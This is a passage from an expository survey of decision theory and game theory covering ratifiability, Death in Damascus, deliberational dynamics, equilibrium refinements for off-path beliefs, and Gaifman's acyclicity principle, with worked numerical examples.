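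In an example of Sobel's, a filmgoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the stand has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the word POPCORN flashes on the screen too briefly for her to notice. She thinks she is so suggestible that she'll go to the stand if and only if the signal has influenced her. To put numbers on the story, let her probability that there is popcorn be 0.01 overall, 0.95 if she goes and almost zero if she doesn't. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't. Staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't.

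The conditional expectation is then 9 for going and about 0 for staying. But she is 99 per cent sure that there is no popcorn, and nothing she does will change that, so the counterfactual expectation of going is −9.8 and she should stay in her seat.

If she follows Eells's procedure, she finds that going looks better, leans towards going, takes that as a sign of popcorn and leans further. By the time her act and the popcorn are independent, she is almost certain that there is popcorn whether or not she goes. Eells's defence gives the right answer about smoking because smoking is better by 10 with or without the lesion, so the final probability of the lesion doesn't matter. In the popcorn case, whether going is better depends on the final probability of popcorn.

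### Decisions that survive being made

Jeffrey's proposal appeared in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. His slogan, which Sobel quotes, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Write a\* for the decision to do a. An act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

V(a | a\*) ≥ V(b | a\*),

where V(b | a\*) is the average utility the agent expects if it has decided on a but in fact does b. The formula needs a gap between deciding and doing. Jeffrey had in mind accidents such as a stroke that strikes after the decision.

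His example was a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. If both confess, each gets four years in prison, and if neither does, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. If each prisoner's decision matches the other's act with probability 0.99, staying silent is strong evidence that the other stays silent too, so an evidential agent stays silent.

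Requiring ratifiability changes the answer. If a prisoner has decided to confess, the other is probably confessing too, whether or not the first carries out his decision. His expected sentence is then 3.96 years if he confesses and 9.91 if he doesn't. If he has decided to stay silent, his expected sentence is 1.09 years if he does so and 0.04 if he confesses instead. Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable choice. The smoking lesion works the same way, provided that lighting up gives the agent no evidence beyond what its decision to smoke already gave.

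Bas van Fraassen pointed out to Jeffrey that this proviso can fail, for example when whatever would stop one prisoner from confessing would probably stop the other too. If a prisoner decides to confess but somehow stays silent, that silence is evidence that the other prisoner is also silent. Given a decision to confess, the expected sentence is therefore 1.09 years for staying silent and 3.96 years for confessing, so confessing is no longer ratifiable and silence is. Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, and he gave up on ratifiability as a general solution.

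Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's prisoners are realistic, because either both or neither would have to suffer a stroke. He finds the popcorn case more natural. If the filmgoer has firmly decided to stay and then finds herself walking to the stand, the most likely explanation is the signal, and the signal means there is popcorn. Her decision to stay is therefore not ratifiable, but a decision to go is.

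The agent that takes the $10 bill only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits has the same problem. If it decides on the $5 bill but then takes the $10 bill, the obvious explanation is that a cosmic ray has damaged it, in which case the money is no use to it. So its choice of the $5 bill is ratifiable on Jeffrey's definition.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that doesn't depend on slips. Let the states K₁, K₂ and so on be whatever matters to the outcome and lies outside the agent's influence. Then

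U(b | a) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | a) · u(b & Kᵢ),

and a is ratifiable if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every b. The agent takes a as evidence about the state and then compares all its acts in the light of that same evidence.

On this definition, the cosmic-ray agent can no longer ratify taking the five. Taking the five indicates that its circuits are sound, in which case the ten is worth $10. Taking the ten indicates damage, after which both bills are worth nothing to it, so the ten ties with the five and is ratifiable. The definition does not correct the agent that believes the ten is a forgery, since only the five is ratifiable for it. In the popcorn case, both going and staying are ratifiable, and the filmgoer needs her actual opinion about popcorn to choose between them.

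Skyrms's definition requires someone to specify which states lie outside the agent's influence, a step Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Skyrms points out that anyone who has done this could simply choose the act with the highest causal expected utility.

Skyrms also uses the definition to prove a result about agents that know how they will choose. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some information, update on it and then choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, and knows how it will break ties. Even a period of sitting and thinking can count as the information. Such an agent is already certain that it will take a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so the agent gives taking one box probability zero. The conflict with evidential decision theory disappears, but only because the expectation conditional on taking one box is no longer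 defined.

### Death in Damascus

Some decisions have no ratifiable act. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He works from an appointment book, written weeks ago, that almost always names the city where the person will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. In Khan's version, survival adds 10 to her utility and the journey subtracts 1.

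| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the book is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever city she picks. An evidential agent expects to die either way, so she stays to save the fare. If she takes staying as evidence that the book lists Damascus, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. If she takes fleeing as evidence that it lists Aleppo, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9. Neither act is ratifiable, because each is worth less than the other on the evidence that choosing it provides.

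Causal decision theory gives advice at any given moment, but the advice depends on what the traveller expects to do. If q is her probability of fleeing, her probability that Death is going to Aleppo is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), so staying looks better the more she expects to flee. Fusco notes in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that the agent's probabilities in Newcomb's problem also depend on what she expects to do, but the advice stays the same. As she leans towards taking both boxes, she becomes more pessimistic about the million, but the expected payoff of taking both remains exactly $1,000 higher than that of taking one.

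Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which the agent's act probabilities and its expected utilities adjust to each other. The agent compares each act with the status quo, the average of all the acts' values weighted by their current probabilities. Acts that beat the status quo gain probability. This changes the agent's opinion about the state of the world, which changes the values of the acts. In one simple rule of this kind, when fleeing beats the status quo by an amount g, the new probability of fleeing is

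(kq + g) / (k + g),

where a larger k makes the agent more cautious. When staying is better, the same rule raises the probability of staying. With k = 10 and a traveller who starts out fairly sure that she'll stay, the process runs as follows.

| Round | Probability of fleeing | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 4.41 | 4.59 |
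| 3 | 0.445 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Limit | 0.449 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

At a probability of 0.449, the two acts are equally good. (Khan gives 0.474, but Khan's own payoffs and a 99 per cent reliable Death give 0.449.) The traveller's opinions are now stable, but she still has not decided where to go. If she has a device that can send her to Aleppo with exactly that probability, she can use it without wishing she had done otherwise. James Joyce counts either city as permissible at this point, because they have the same value. Skyrms warns that a suitable device may not exist or may cost too much, and that a good enough predictor might foresee its result. He adds that an agent who sees in advance that no act is ratifiable may as well take the one that looks best now and accept the regret.

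The case is therefore a reason not to require ratifiability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that in the early 1980s many people wanted to add it to causal decision theory, and one of his examples shows why. An agent thinks a white box is as likely to contain $1,000,000 as $1, so opening it has an expected payoff of $500,000.50, far more than a black box could hold. But choosing the white box would reveal that a predictor has almost certainly put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. It seems wrong for the agent to ignore information they are about to have. But a strict ratifiability requirement would forbid the traveller both to stay and to flee, and she must do one or the other.

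### When the starting point decides

Other decisions have too many ratifiable acts. Fusco imagines someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted he would go. He has collected money in Hoboken for years, so he gives staying a probability of 0.75. He treats the predictor as infallible, so he values staying at 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going at 0.25 × 15 = $3.75.

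Skyrms's process makes him surer and surer that he'll stay, until he is certain that the money is in Hoboken. He is right, and he collects $10. If he had started with a probability above 0.4 of going to Secaucus, the same process would have led him to go there and collect $15. An evidential agent just compares $15 with $10 and takes the bus to Secaucus.

This is uncomfortably close to the agent that takes the $5 because it expects to. But the man in Hoboken has no false belief, because Secaucus really is empty given that he stays. Fusco's version of causal decision theory permits him to deliberate his way to Secaucus, even though his prospects get worse at first. The status quo is worth about $6.56 at the start, falls to $6 when his probability of going reaches 0.4, and then climbs to $15. The theory doesn't require this route, so he may also stay at home.

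Fusco uses the same dependence against a proof by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga describes a bet on a theory of physical law and a Newcomb problem built on the same theory, and shows that no single set of probabilities lets causal decision theory give the intuitive answer to both. Fusco replies that an agent can start both problems with the same probabilities but finish with different ones, because the prizes change what it expects to do. To illustrate this with her Hoboken resident, suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she foresaw that he would stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. Starting with the same probabilities as before, he now goes to Secaucus.

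Simon Huttegger has tried to rescue Eells's defence by adding a further process. As his agent deliberates, the probability of each state given one act and its probability given the other gradually move together until they meet. In Newcomb's problem this always leads an evidential agent to take both boxes, since taking both is worth $1,000 more wherever the probabilities meet. Khan applies the idea to Death in Damascus. If the two probabilities move at the same speed, they meet halfway. A traveller who starts with a probability of 0.01 that Death is going to Aleppo if she stays, and 0.99 if she flees, ends at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so she becomes certain to stay. If she starts with 0.85 instead of 0.99, she ends at 0.43, where fleeing is worth 4.7 and staying is worth 4.3.

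She could reach the causal theorist's 0.449 only if she started at exactly the right point or the two processes ran at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan considers such a reconciliation forced. As with the popcorn, the process makes act and state independent without giving the agent any good reason for the state's resulting probability.

Skyrms had already found a limit on such processes. Suppose an agent is certain that a "nice demon" has predicted its act and arranged a reward for it, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If the agent later raised the probability of a mismatch between act and arrangement above zero, it would be open to a Dutch book, because a bettor could first get a ticket on the mismatch from it for nothing and later sell the ticket back at a positive price. A coherent agent must therefore keep treating its act as perfect evidence of the arrangement while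 both acts have positive probability, so the acts' conditional expectations stay at 1 and 2. If the agent settles on the first act, the causal expected utilities of the two acts end at 1 and 0, and the two theories never come to agree. Skyrms allows that a defender of Eells might say that no rational agent should start with such certainty.

### Fixed conditional probabilities

According to Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, ratifiability was Jeffrey's first attempt to defuse Newcomb problems. In later work, Jeffrey looked at how an agent expects its opinions to change as it deliberates. He suggested that an agent faces a genuine decision only if the probabilities of states given acts stay fixed while the act probabilities change, a condition he called rigidity. Changes in the agent's opinions about its acts then determine the changes in its other opinions, and Jeffrey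 thought this was what it meant to regard an act as influencing a state.

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent starts with a probability of 0.28 that it will smoke. Suppose deliberation raises this to 0.9. If the probabilities of the lesion given smoking and given abstaining stay at 0.52 and 0.08, the agent's probability of having the lesion rises from 0.2 to 0.47, which is a strange result of merely thinking about whether to smoke. If the agent instead keeps its probability of having the lesion at 0.2, because deliberation can't change a condition present from birth, the probability of the lesion given smoking can be at most 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. It can't stay at 0.52, so rigidity fails, and on Jeffrey's later view the agent isn't facing a genuine decision.

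Rigid conditional probabilities are probably not a sign of causal belief. Fusco's traveller has them, because her trust in Death's book stays fixed as she walks towards Aleppo, but she is certain that walking doesn't change what the book says.

The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes this combination part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. He requires that nothing a participant knows, including how the deliberation is going, should change the probability that the prediction is correct given either act. If B is everything the participant knows and R is the predictor's accuracy, then

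P(correct | one box & B) = P(correct | both boxes & B) = R.

Without this stability condition, the participant couldn't reliably infer anything about its own case from statistics about other people. In a vignette that Neal criticises, a philosophy student learns before playing that the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her field of study acts as a tickle, and even an evidential agent in her place would take both boxes.

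Neal thinks that a student who didn't know how philosophers usually choose, and who considered herself typical of them, could meet the condition. Her own choice would then be her best evidence about the others, and so about the prediction. He argues that she should still take both boxes, for the usual causal reason. If he is right that ordinary statistics could support such a setup, Jeffrey's rigidity holds in a case where the act has no influence on the state and the participant still has a decision to make.

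Eells's agents don't meet the stability condition. Neal attributes this to Eells's assumption that everyone who faces the problem is rational. They would then all choose alike, and the predictor would have no differences to detect. Randomising also breaks the condition. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. If the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the result of the randomising, it is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that the prediction was one box, so the prediction is certainly correct if they take one box and certainly wrong if they take both. Neal weakens the condition for such cases, requiring only that the participant's overall probability of a correct prediction stay at R.

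## 1975 to 1993: how game theory constrains beliefs about moves nobody expects to make

An agent that knows how it will choose gives its other options probability zero, so expectations conditional on those options are undefined. Game theorists often face this problem, because an equilibrium predicts what every player will do and gives probability zero to every other move. But whether a player is right to avoid a move depends on what would happen if the player made it.

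### A firm that never enters a market

Suppose a firm decides every year whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market.

| | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2 | 3 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent starts a price war | 0 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 3 | 1 |

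If the entrant came in, the incumbent would share the market, because sharing pays the incumbent 1 and a price war pays it 0. Entry would therefore pay the entrant 3. But the entrant believes that entry would lead to a price war and pay it 0, so it stays out every year and collects 2.

Bayes' rule can't correct the entrant's belief, because the entrant's probability of a price war given entry is P(war & entry)/P(entry), which is 0/0. Nash equilibrium, game theory's basic solution concept, doesn't exclude the belief either. It requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the others' strategies, where a strategy is a complete plan that includes moves for situations that never arise. If the incumbent plans a price war, the entrant does best to stay out. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 3 whatever it plans, so planning a war is also a best response.

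*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) discusses almost the same game, except that staying out yields 1, and traces the first remedy to Reinhard Selten in 1965. Selten required the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be treated as a game of its own. The part after entry is one of these. Only the incumbent moves in it, and the incumbent does better by sharing, so an entrant that knows this should expect 3 from entering.

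### Trembling hands

The 1965 rule, now called subgame perfection, has no grip where a player has to move without knowing exactly what has happened. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, therefore proposed a stricter test, in which players sometimes slip. Each time a player moves, there is a small probability ε that it suffers "momentary insanity" and picks a move at random. If it intends to make move c with probability s(c), it actually makes it with probability

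(1 − ε) · s(c) + ε · σ(c),

where σ(c) is the chance that a player in this state picks c. Selten assumed that σ(c) is above zero for every move, so no move has probability zero and Bayes' rule always applies. He also assumed that slips are independent of one another. A set of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the slips become rarer.

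Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by accident 1 per cent of the time. Planning a price war then lowers the incumbent's average payoff by 0.01 × 1, so it plans to share instead. If the incumbent also starts a war by accident 1 per cent of the time, the entrant's average payoff from entering is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, so it should enter. The same is true if accidents are rarer, so staying out is not a perfect equilibrium.

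The entrant never has to slip for this to work, because it reasons from the incumbent's payoffs. An artificial agent that sometimes acts at random learns by trying instead. A banknote has no payoffs to reason from, so trembles are less help to the agent that takes the $5 bill because it believes the $10 bill is a forgery. Game theorists treat such facts as moves by "nature" and usually include nature's probabilities in the game's description, so that the players know them. That assumption would correct the agent, but without it the agent can imagine any number of slips towards the $10 bill and still expect a forgery each time.

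### Beliefs as limits

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the players' beliefs an explicit part of the solution. Their object of study is an assessment, which consists of a strategy for every player and a belief for every point at which a player might have to move. The belief gives a probability to each history of the game that the player can't rule out. In a sequential equilibrium, every player's strategy is optimal at every such point, given its beliefs there, and the beliefs are consistent. An assessment is consistent if there is a sequence of strategies, each giving every move positive probability, that approaches the players' actual strategies and satisfies

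μ(x) = lim P_k(x | h).

Here h is what the player knows when it moves, x is a history compatible with h, and P_k is the probability calculated from the k-th strategies in the sequence. The player holds the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if everyone had a very small chance of making a mistake.

In the entry game, the incumbent sees that the other firm has entered, so consistency adds no further constraint. The false belief is ruled out because a price war is not optimal once the incumbent has to move. Consistency matters when the incumbent sees less of what the other firm did. Another of van Damme's games can be told as a story about entry in which the firm can enter with a strong product or a weak one, and the incumbent can't tell which.

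| Entrant's payoff, incumbent's payoff | Incumbent shares | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter with the strong product | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Enter with the weak product | 0, 1 | 0, 5 |

The incumbent should fight if it thinks the chance that an entrant has the weak product is above one in five. Suppose the firm means to stay out, enters with the weak product by accident with probability ε, and enters with the strong one with probability ε². Given entry, the probability of the weak product is

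ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The incumbent therefore plans to fight, and the firm stays out for 2 when it could have had 3. If the two slip rates are swapped, the limit is 0, the incumbent shares, and the firm enters. Both beliefs are consistent, since Kreps and Wilson require only that some sequence of slips should lead to the belief.

Roger Myerson had already proposed in 1978 that worse mistakes should be far less likely than milder ones. If the incumbent fights, the entrant gets 0 with the weak product and 1 with the strong one, so the incumbent should suppose that an accidental entrant has the strong product, and it then does better to share. Splitting the firm's decision into two moves has the same effect, because a firm that has already entered always does better with the strong product. Uncomfortably, the result of applying Selten's and Kreps and Wilson's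 conditions depends on whether the firm's choice is written as one decision or two.

### What a deviation can reveal

Trembles restrict beliefs much more tightly when it comes to facts the deviating player doesn't know. Let K be such a fact, for example that the incumbent has large cash reserves. Since the entrant can't tell whether K is true, Kreps and Wilson's construction gives it the same chance ε of entering by accident either way. Then

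P(K | entry) = P(K) · ε / [P(K) · ε + P(not-K) · ε] = P(K).

The ε cancels, so the result is the same however rare the slips are. The entrant therefore learns nothing from its own deviation about what other players know or have done. This depends on the slips being independent of K. If the entrant slipped with probability ε when K was true and ε² when K was false, the probability of K given entry would approach 1 as ε approached 0, even if K had started with a probability of one in a million.

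The cosmic-ray agent lacks this kind of constraint. If slips were independent, taking the ten would no longer be evidence of damage, so the agent would take it. Like Price's condition, this assumption also favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who models the problem with independent slips has already assumed the case for two boxes.

Other players may learn something from a deviation, because a player who knows whether K is true can slip at different rates in the two cases. But they can't learn what the deviating player didn't know. Economists call this principle "no signalling what you don't know". *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) imposes a version of it without sequences of slips, for games in which everyone sees all the moves and each player has independent private information. In these games, beliefs about one player's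 private information may change only in response to that player's own moves.

An example from Watson (2025), *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, retold here as a story, shows what can go wrong without it. A seller has a product that is good or bad with equal probability, and she doesn't know which. She chooses a test, and a buyer sees both the test and the result. The buyer gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 2 by buying a bad one. A perfectly accurate test leads to a sale half the time. If the seller instead chooses a lenient test that passes every good product and half the bad ones, three quarters of products pass. A product that passes has a two-thirds chance of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to buy, so the seller does better with the lenient test.

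Suppose, though, that the buyer expects the accurate test and would take a switch to the lenient one as proof that the product is bad, so the seller keeps the accurate test. If Bayes' rule applies only to events the buyer expected, nothing rules out this reaction, even though the seller's choice can't reveal whether the product is bad because she doesn't know.

Fudenberg and Tirole's definition doesn't cover this game, so Watson proposes a condition that does. If a player regards two matters as independent and gets separate information about each, it must update its belief about each separately, using Bayes' rule wherever possible. Although the lenient test had probability zero, the good product had probability one half, so the buyer must start from one half and move to two thirds after a pass.

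### Probabilities conditional on the impossible

One can also make these beliefs well defined without any slips, by taking conditional probabilities as basic. A conditional probability system supplies a probability distribution for every event that could be true, including events of probability zero. The distributions must fit together by the chain rule. If X is part of Y and Y is part of Z, then

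P(X | Z) = P(X | Y) · P(Y | Z).

When P(Y | Z) is positive, this equation gives the usual ratio. When Y is entry and has probability zero, the equation becomes 0 = P(X | Y) · 0, which is true whatever P(X | Y) is. The entrant's probability of a price war given entry is now defined, but it can be anything from 0 to 1.

Lexicographic probabilities reach a similar result with a ranked list of distributions. An agent compares its options by the top distribution and uses the next one only to break ties. To find a probability given some event, it uses the highest distribution on the list that gives the event a positive probability. This explains why the incumbent should plan to share. Its top distribution has the entrant staying out, so both plans yield 3. If the next distribution has the entrant entering, sharing yields 1 and fighting yields 0, which breaks the tie in favor of sharing. But the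 method doesn't restrict what the lower distributions contain, so the entrant can put a price war in every one of its own.

In 1996, Pierpaolo Battigalli added an independence requirement to conditional probability systems: roughly, learning about one player's strategy shouldn't change one's beliefs about another's. An entrant that thinks the incumbent plans to share then can't also think that, if it enters, the incumbent will turn out to have planned a war. But the entrant can think, whether or not it enters, that the incumbent plans a war. The requirement would correct the cosmic-ray agent's mistake but not the forgery agent's.

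### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

All these conditions belong to theories in which players can work out a great deal about one another in advance. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, proposed weaker requirements. Each player's strategy must be a best response to that player's beliefs, which must be correct about the moves that players actually make but may be false about other moves.

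The entrant meets this definition. It expects 2 from staying out and gets 2. The incumbent intends to share if anyone enters, but nobody does, so the entrant never sees evidence against its belief, however long it plays. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such beliefs "superstitions".

With two players, the superstition leads to the same outcome as the Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent actually plans a war, but with three it can lead to an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game in which either of two players can pass the move to a third, who doesn't know which of them did it. One player declines because it expects the third to go right, and the other declines because it expects the third to go left. They can't both be correct,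 but neither finds out because the third player never gets to move.

Levine and Fudenberg also stated conditions on beliefs that were supposed to guarantee a Nash outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved the result under a stricter condition. The original conditions still guarantee a Nash outcome in games with "observed deviators", roughly games where players can always tell who departed from the expected moves.

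Dekel and colleagues remove the superstition in the entry game by letting players use what they know about one another's payoffs. The entrant knows that the incumbent prefers a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0, so it must expect the incumbent to share. An entrant that knows nothing about the incumbent's payoffs may keep its belief. This seems right, because it has not tried entering and has learned nothing else from which it could work out the result.

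### Acts that happen only by mistake

Dekel and colleagues limit this reasoning by having players rely on their knowledge of an opponent's payoffs only until the opponent does something unexpected. After that, players may suspect that they were wrong about what the opponent wants. Selten's trembles don't allow for this, because everyone expects a player to behave sensibly at its next move no matter how many slips it has made.

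Suppose a player has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged. A sound player makes the wrong move once in a thousand times, and a damaged one half the time. Before the game, the chance of a wrong move is about 0.6 per cent. After one wrong move, the probability of damage is 83 per cent and the chance of another wrong move is 42 per cent. If wrong moves were independent, as Selten assumed, the chance of another would still be about 0.6 per cent. As sound players become more reliable, a wrong move becomes stronger evidence of damage, unless the chance of damage falls even faster than sound players' error rate.

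Selten himself showed how much this can matter by imagining an incumbent with shops in many towns, facing a new entrant in each. If the incumbent reasons back from the last town, it should share the market every time. Yet most people expect it to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest. According to van Damme, later models supported that expectation by adding a tiny probability that the incumbent prefers to fight. While many towns remain, the incumbent in these models always acts as if it has that preference, and entrants stay out. The early entrants are therefore correct to believe that entry would lead to a price war, a belief that is a superstition when there is only one town.

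Kreps and Wilson instead supposed that a player who reaches a point that should never arise adopts a new hypothesis about which strategies the players have been following. They claimed that consistent beliefs always fit some such hypothesis, but Kreps and Ramey proved in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987) that some consistent beliefs fit none. Van Damme also finds the idea strange. If the player now thinks that its opponents were following other strategies, it should presumably expect them to keep following those, but in a sequential equilibrium it responds to the original ones.

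A player can also avoid an act because he might slip later himself. In another of van Damme's games, a player can do the last step of a task himself or leave it to a partner, and he gets 1 if the step goes right and 0 if it doesn't. If he expects to slip 2 per cent of the time and the partner 1 per cent, doing it himself is worth 0.98 and leaving it to the partner 0.99. Selten's definition permits him to leave it, although he could get 1 by doing the step correctly. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) compares this definition with van Damme's 1984 definition, under which a player allows for other people's slips but assumes he will carry out his own plan, and so would do the step himself.

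If slips are independent, an agent can work out what an act would lead to without asking why it would do it. This helps the cosmic-ray agent, which ends up taking the ten on purpose, so taking it no longer indicates damage. But suppose an agent always takes the ten, for good reasons, and considers taking the five. It would take the five only if something went wrong, and the same fault might also stop it from spending the money.

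## 1999: Gaifman's acyclicity principle and its constraint on prior probabilities

Some game theorists assume that a player's slips are independent of the facts, so the player can't learn about those facts by watching its own moves. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) argues for a similar independence without assuming that agents slip. He thinks an agent who counts its own choice among its reasons for choosing makes the same kind of mistake as someone trying to work out whether "this sentence is false" is true.

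### Sentences and choices that refer to themselves

If someone says "What I am saying now is false", the statement is false if it is true and true if it is false. This is the Liar paradox. Calling the statement neither true nor false doesn't remove the paradox, because it returns with "What I am saying now is not true", which seems to be true if it is neither. Gaifman argues that the speaker hasn't said anything that could be true. To find out whether a statement about another statement is true, we have to check the other statement, and here that leads back to the one we started with. "What I am saying now is true" has the same defect, although it doesn't produce a contradiction.

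Gaifman's puzzle of the Irrational Man turns this into a choice. Adam can take one box and get $10, or two boxes and get $20. Mr Z., who reasons perfectly and always keeps his word, promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally, which means choosing one option while believing that he would gain more from the other. Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam is tempted to do it for the bonus. But if he expects $110 from one box and $20 from two, taking one box is rational, and he gets only $10. If he decides that taking two boxes must then be irrational and does so for the bonus, that choice becomes rational too, and he gets only $20.

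Suppose Adam realises that he can't get the bonus on purpose and settles for $20. Taking one box is now clearly the worse choice, so it is irrational and should earn the bonus after all. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if tossing is rational it earns no bonus, and then taking two boxes is better than an even chance of taking one or two. Koons (1992), in the introduction to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, adapts an example of Gaifman's in which the choice is between an empty box and $100, and the bonus is $1,000, so that taking the empty box is irrational if and only if it isn't.

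Gaifman concludes that Adam should leave the promise out of his reasoning and take both boxes. Some people told Gaifman that the game is inconsistent, like a game you can win only by trying to lose. He answers that the promise gives a rational agent no way of getting $100, so Adam's best available outcome is $20. The promise is still meaningful to everyone else, because Mr Z. owes Adam $100 if Adam takes one box on a whim while believing that it is the worse option.

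Gaifman compares this to a paradox of the philosopher G. E. Moore. Anyone else can say that there is a finch in the garden but Moore doesn't believe it, whereas Moore can't say so without incoherence. (Liu and Price also connect Moore's paradox with the ban on act probabilities.)

In a companion puzzle called the Rational Man, Mr Z. promises Adam the $100 bonus for choosing rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. But the bonus isn't an extra reason to take the second box. If that box were hard to open and Adam paid someone $11 to get the $10 out, he would be acting irrationally and would lose the bonus.

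### Cassandra and Jonah

Gaifman's second puzzle is about taking advice from someone who knows you well, which is more common than receiving an offer like Mr Z.'s. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who knows them both and is good at predicting what people will do, advises Eve not to lend. Refusing has a utility of 0, and Eve and Cassandra assess lending as follows.

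| Outcome of lending | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Lending has an expected utility of 8.9 by Eve's probabilities and −3.3 by Cassandra's. Because of Cassandra's good record, Eve gives hers a weight of 0.8 when averaging the two opinions. The result is 0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86, so Eve should refuse.

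But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve, being a good soul, will lend the money anyway. If Eve refuses, this prediction is wrong and Cassandra's record gets worse. Suppose Cassandra's weight then falls to 0.7. Lending is now worth 0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she lends, the prediction is right, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should have refused.

The loop can arise without averaging. Suppose Eve follows any adviser who has been right in at least 80 per cent of five or more predictions, and otherwise does what she wants, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, and she no longer qualifies. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, and Eve has ignored a qualified adviser.

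Jonah is an adviser who adds, "And I know you'll take my advice." Suppose he gives the same probabilities as Cassandra, and Eve initially gives him a weight of 0.7. She should lend, since lending is worth 0.36. But if she refuses, as he advises, his prediction comes true, and if she then raises his weight to 0.8, she'll think she was right to refuse. Jonah's prediction gives her a reason to take advice she would otherwise reject.

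Gaifman thinks that Eve can't use an adviser's judgement to make a choice and also use that choice to assess the adviser. She should keep Cassandra's weight at 0.8 and refuse. She can still take into account that Cassandra made the second prediction. If Cassandra tells her about it in person, Eve may find this odd and trust her less, but that effect is the same whatever Eve then does, so it doesn't create a loop.

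### Reasons for an act and reasons for choosing it

Gaifman's acyclicity principle, AC, is a general rule about sentences of the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A is something the agent can bring about and R is enough to justify doing so. R may refer to any of the options, but not essentially to the agent's choosing among them. A reference is essential if the agent can't restate the reasons without it.

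Gaifman presents AC as a coherence requirement, beyond the probability axioms, for anyone who acts on reasons. If Mr Z. offers an agent $100 for making A true, the agent has a good reason to do it. If he instead offers $100 for *choosing* to make A true, the agent can only make A true and perhaps appear to intend it. Gaifman thinks it would make no sense to try to produce the intention in order to have it, even if Mr Z. had a device that detected intentions. Likewise, a person can do a good deed but can't set out to do it for the right reasons, because either those are her reasons or they aren't.

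Gaifman makes an exception for signalling. Someone may meet a friend at the airport, although she needs no help, so that she will know he chose to come. His choosing is then one of his reasons, but only as something she will know about. Gaifman extends the exception to people who want to impress their future selves, and he treats an agent that signals to itself as two people. His example is the woman in Godard's film *Breathless* who turns her lover in to the police to convince herself that she doesn't love him.

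An agent that uses an estimate of how likely it is to choose A is referring to its own choosing, so AC implies both Spohn's ban on act probabilities and Levi's claim that agents can't know what they will choose while deliberating. In Gaifman's view, an agent also can't reason from the possibility that something outside its control causes its choice, even if that possibility is real. Spohn similarly holds that his ban means acts have no causes in the agent's decision model.

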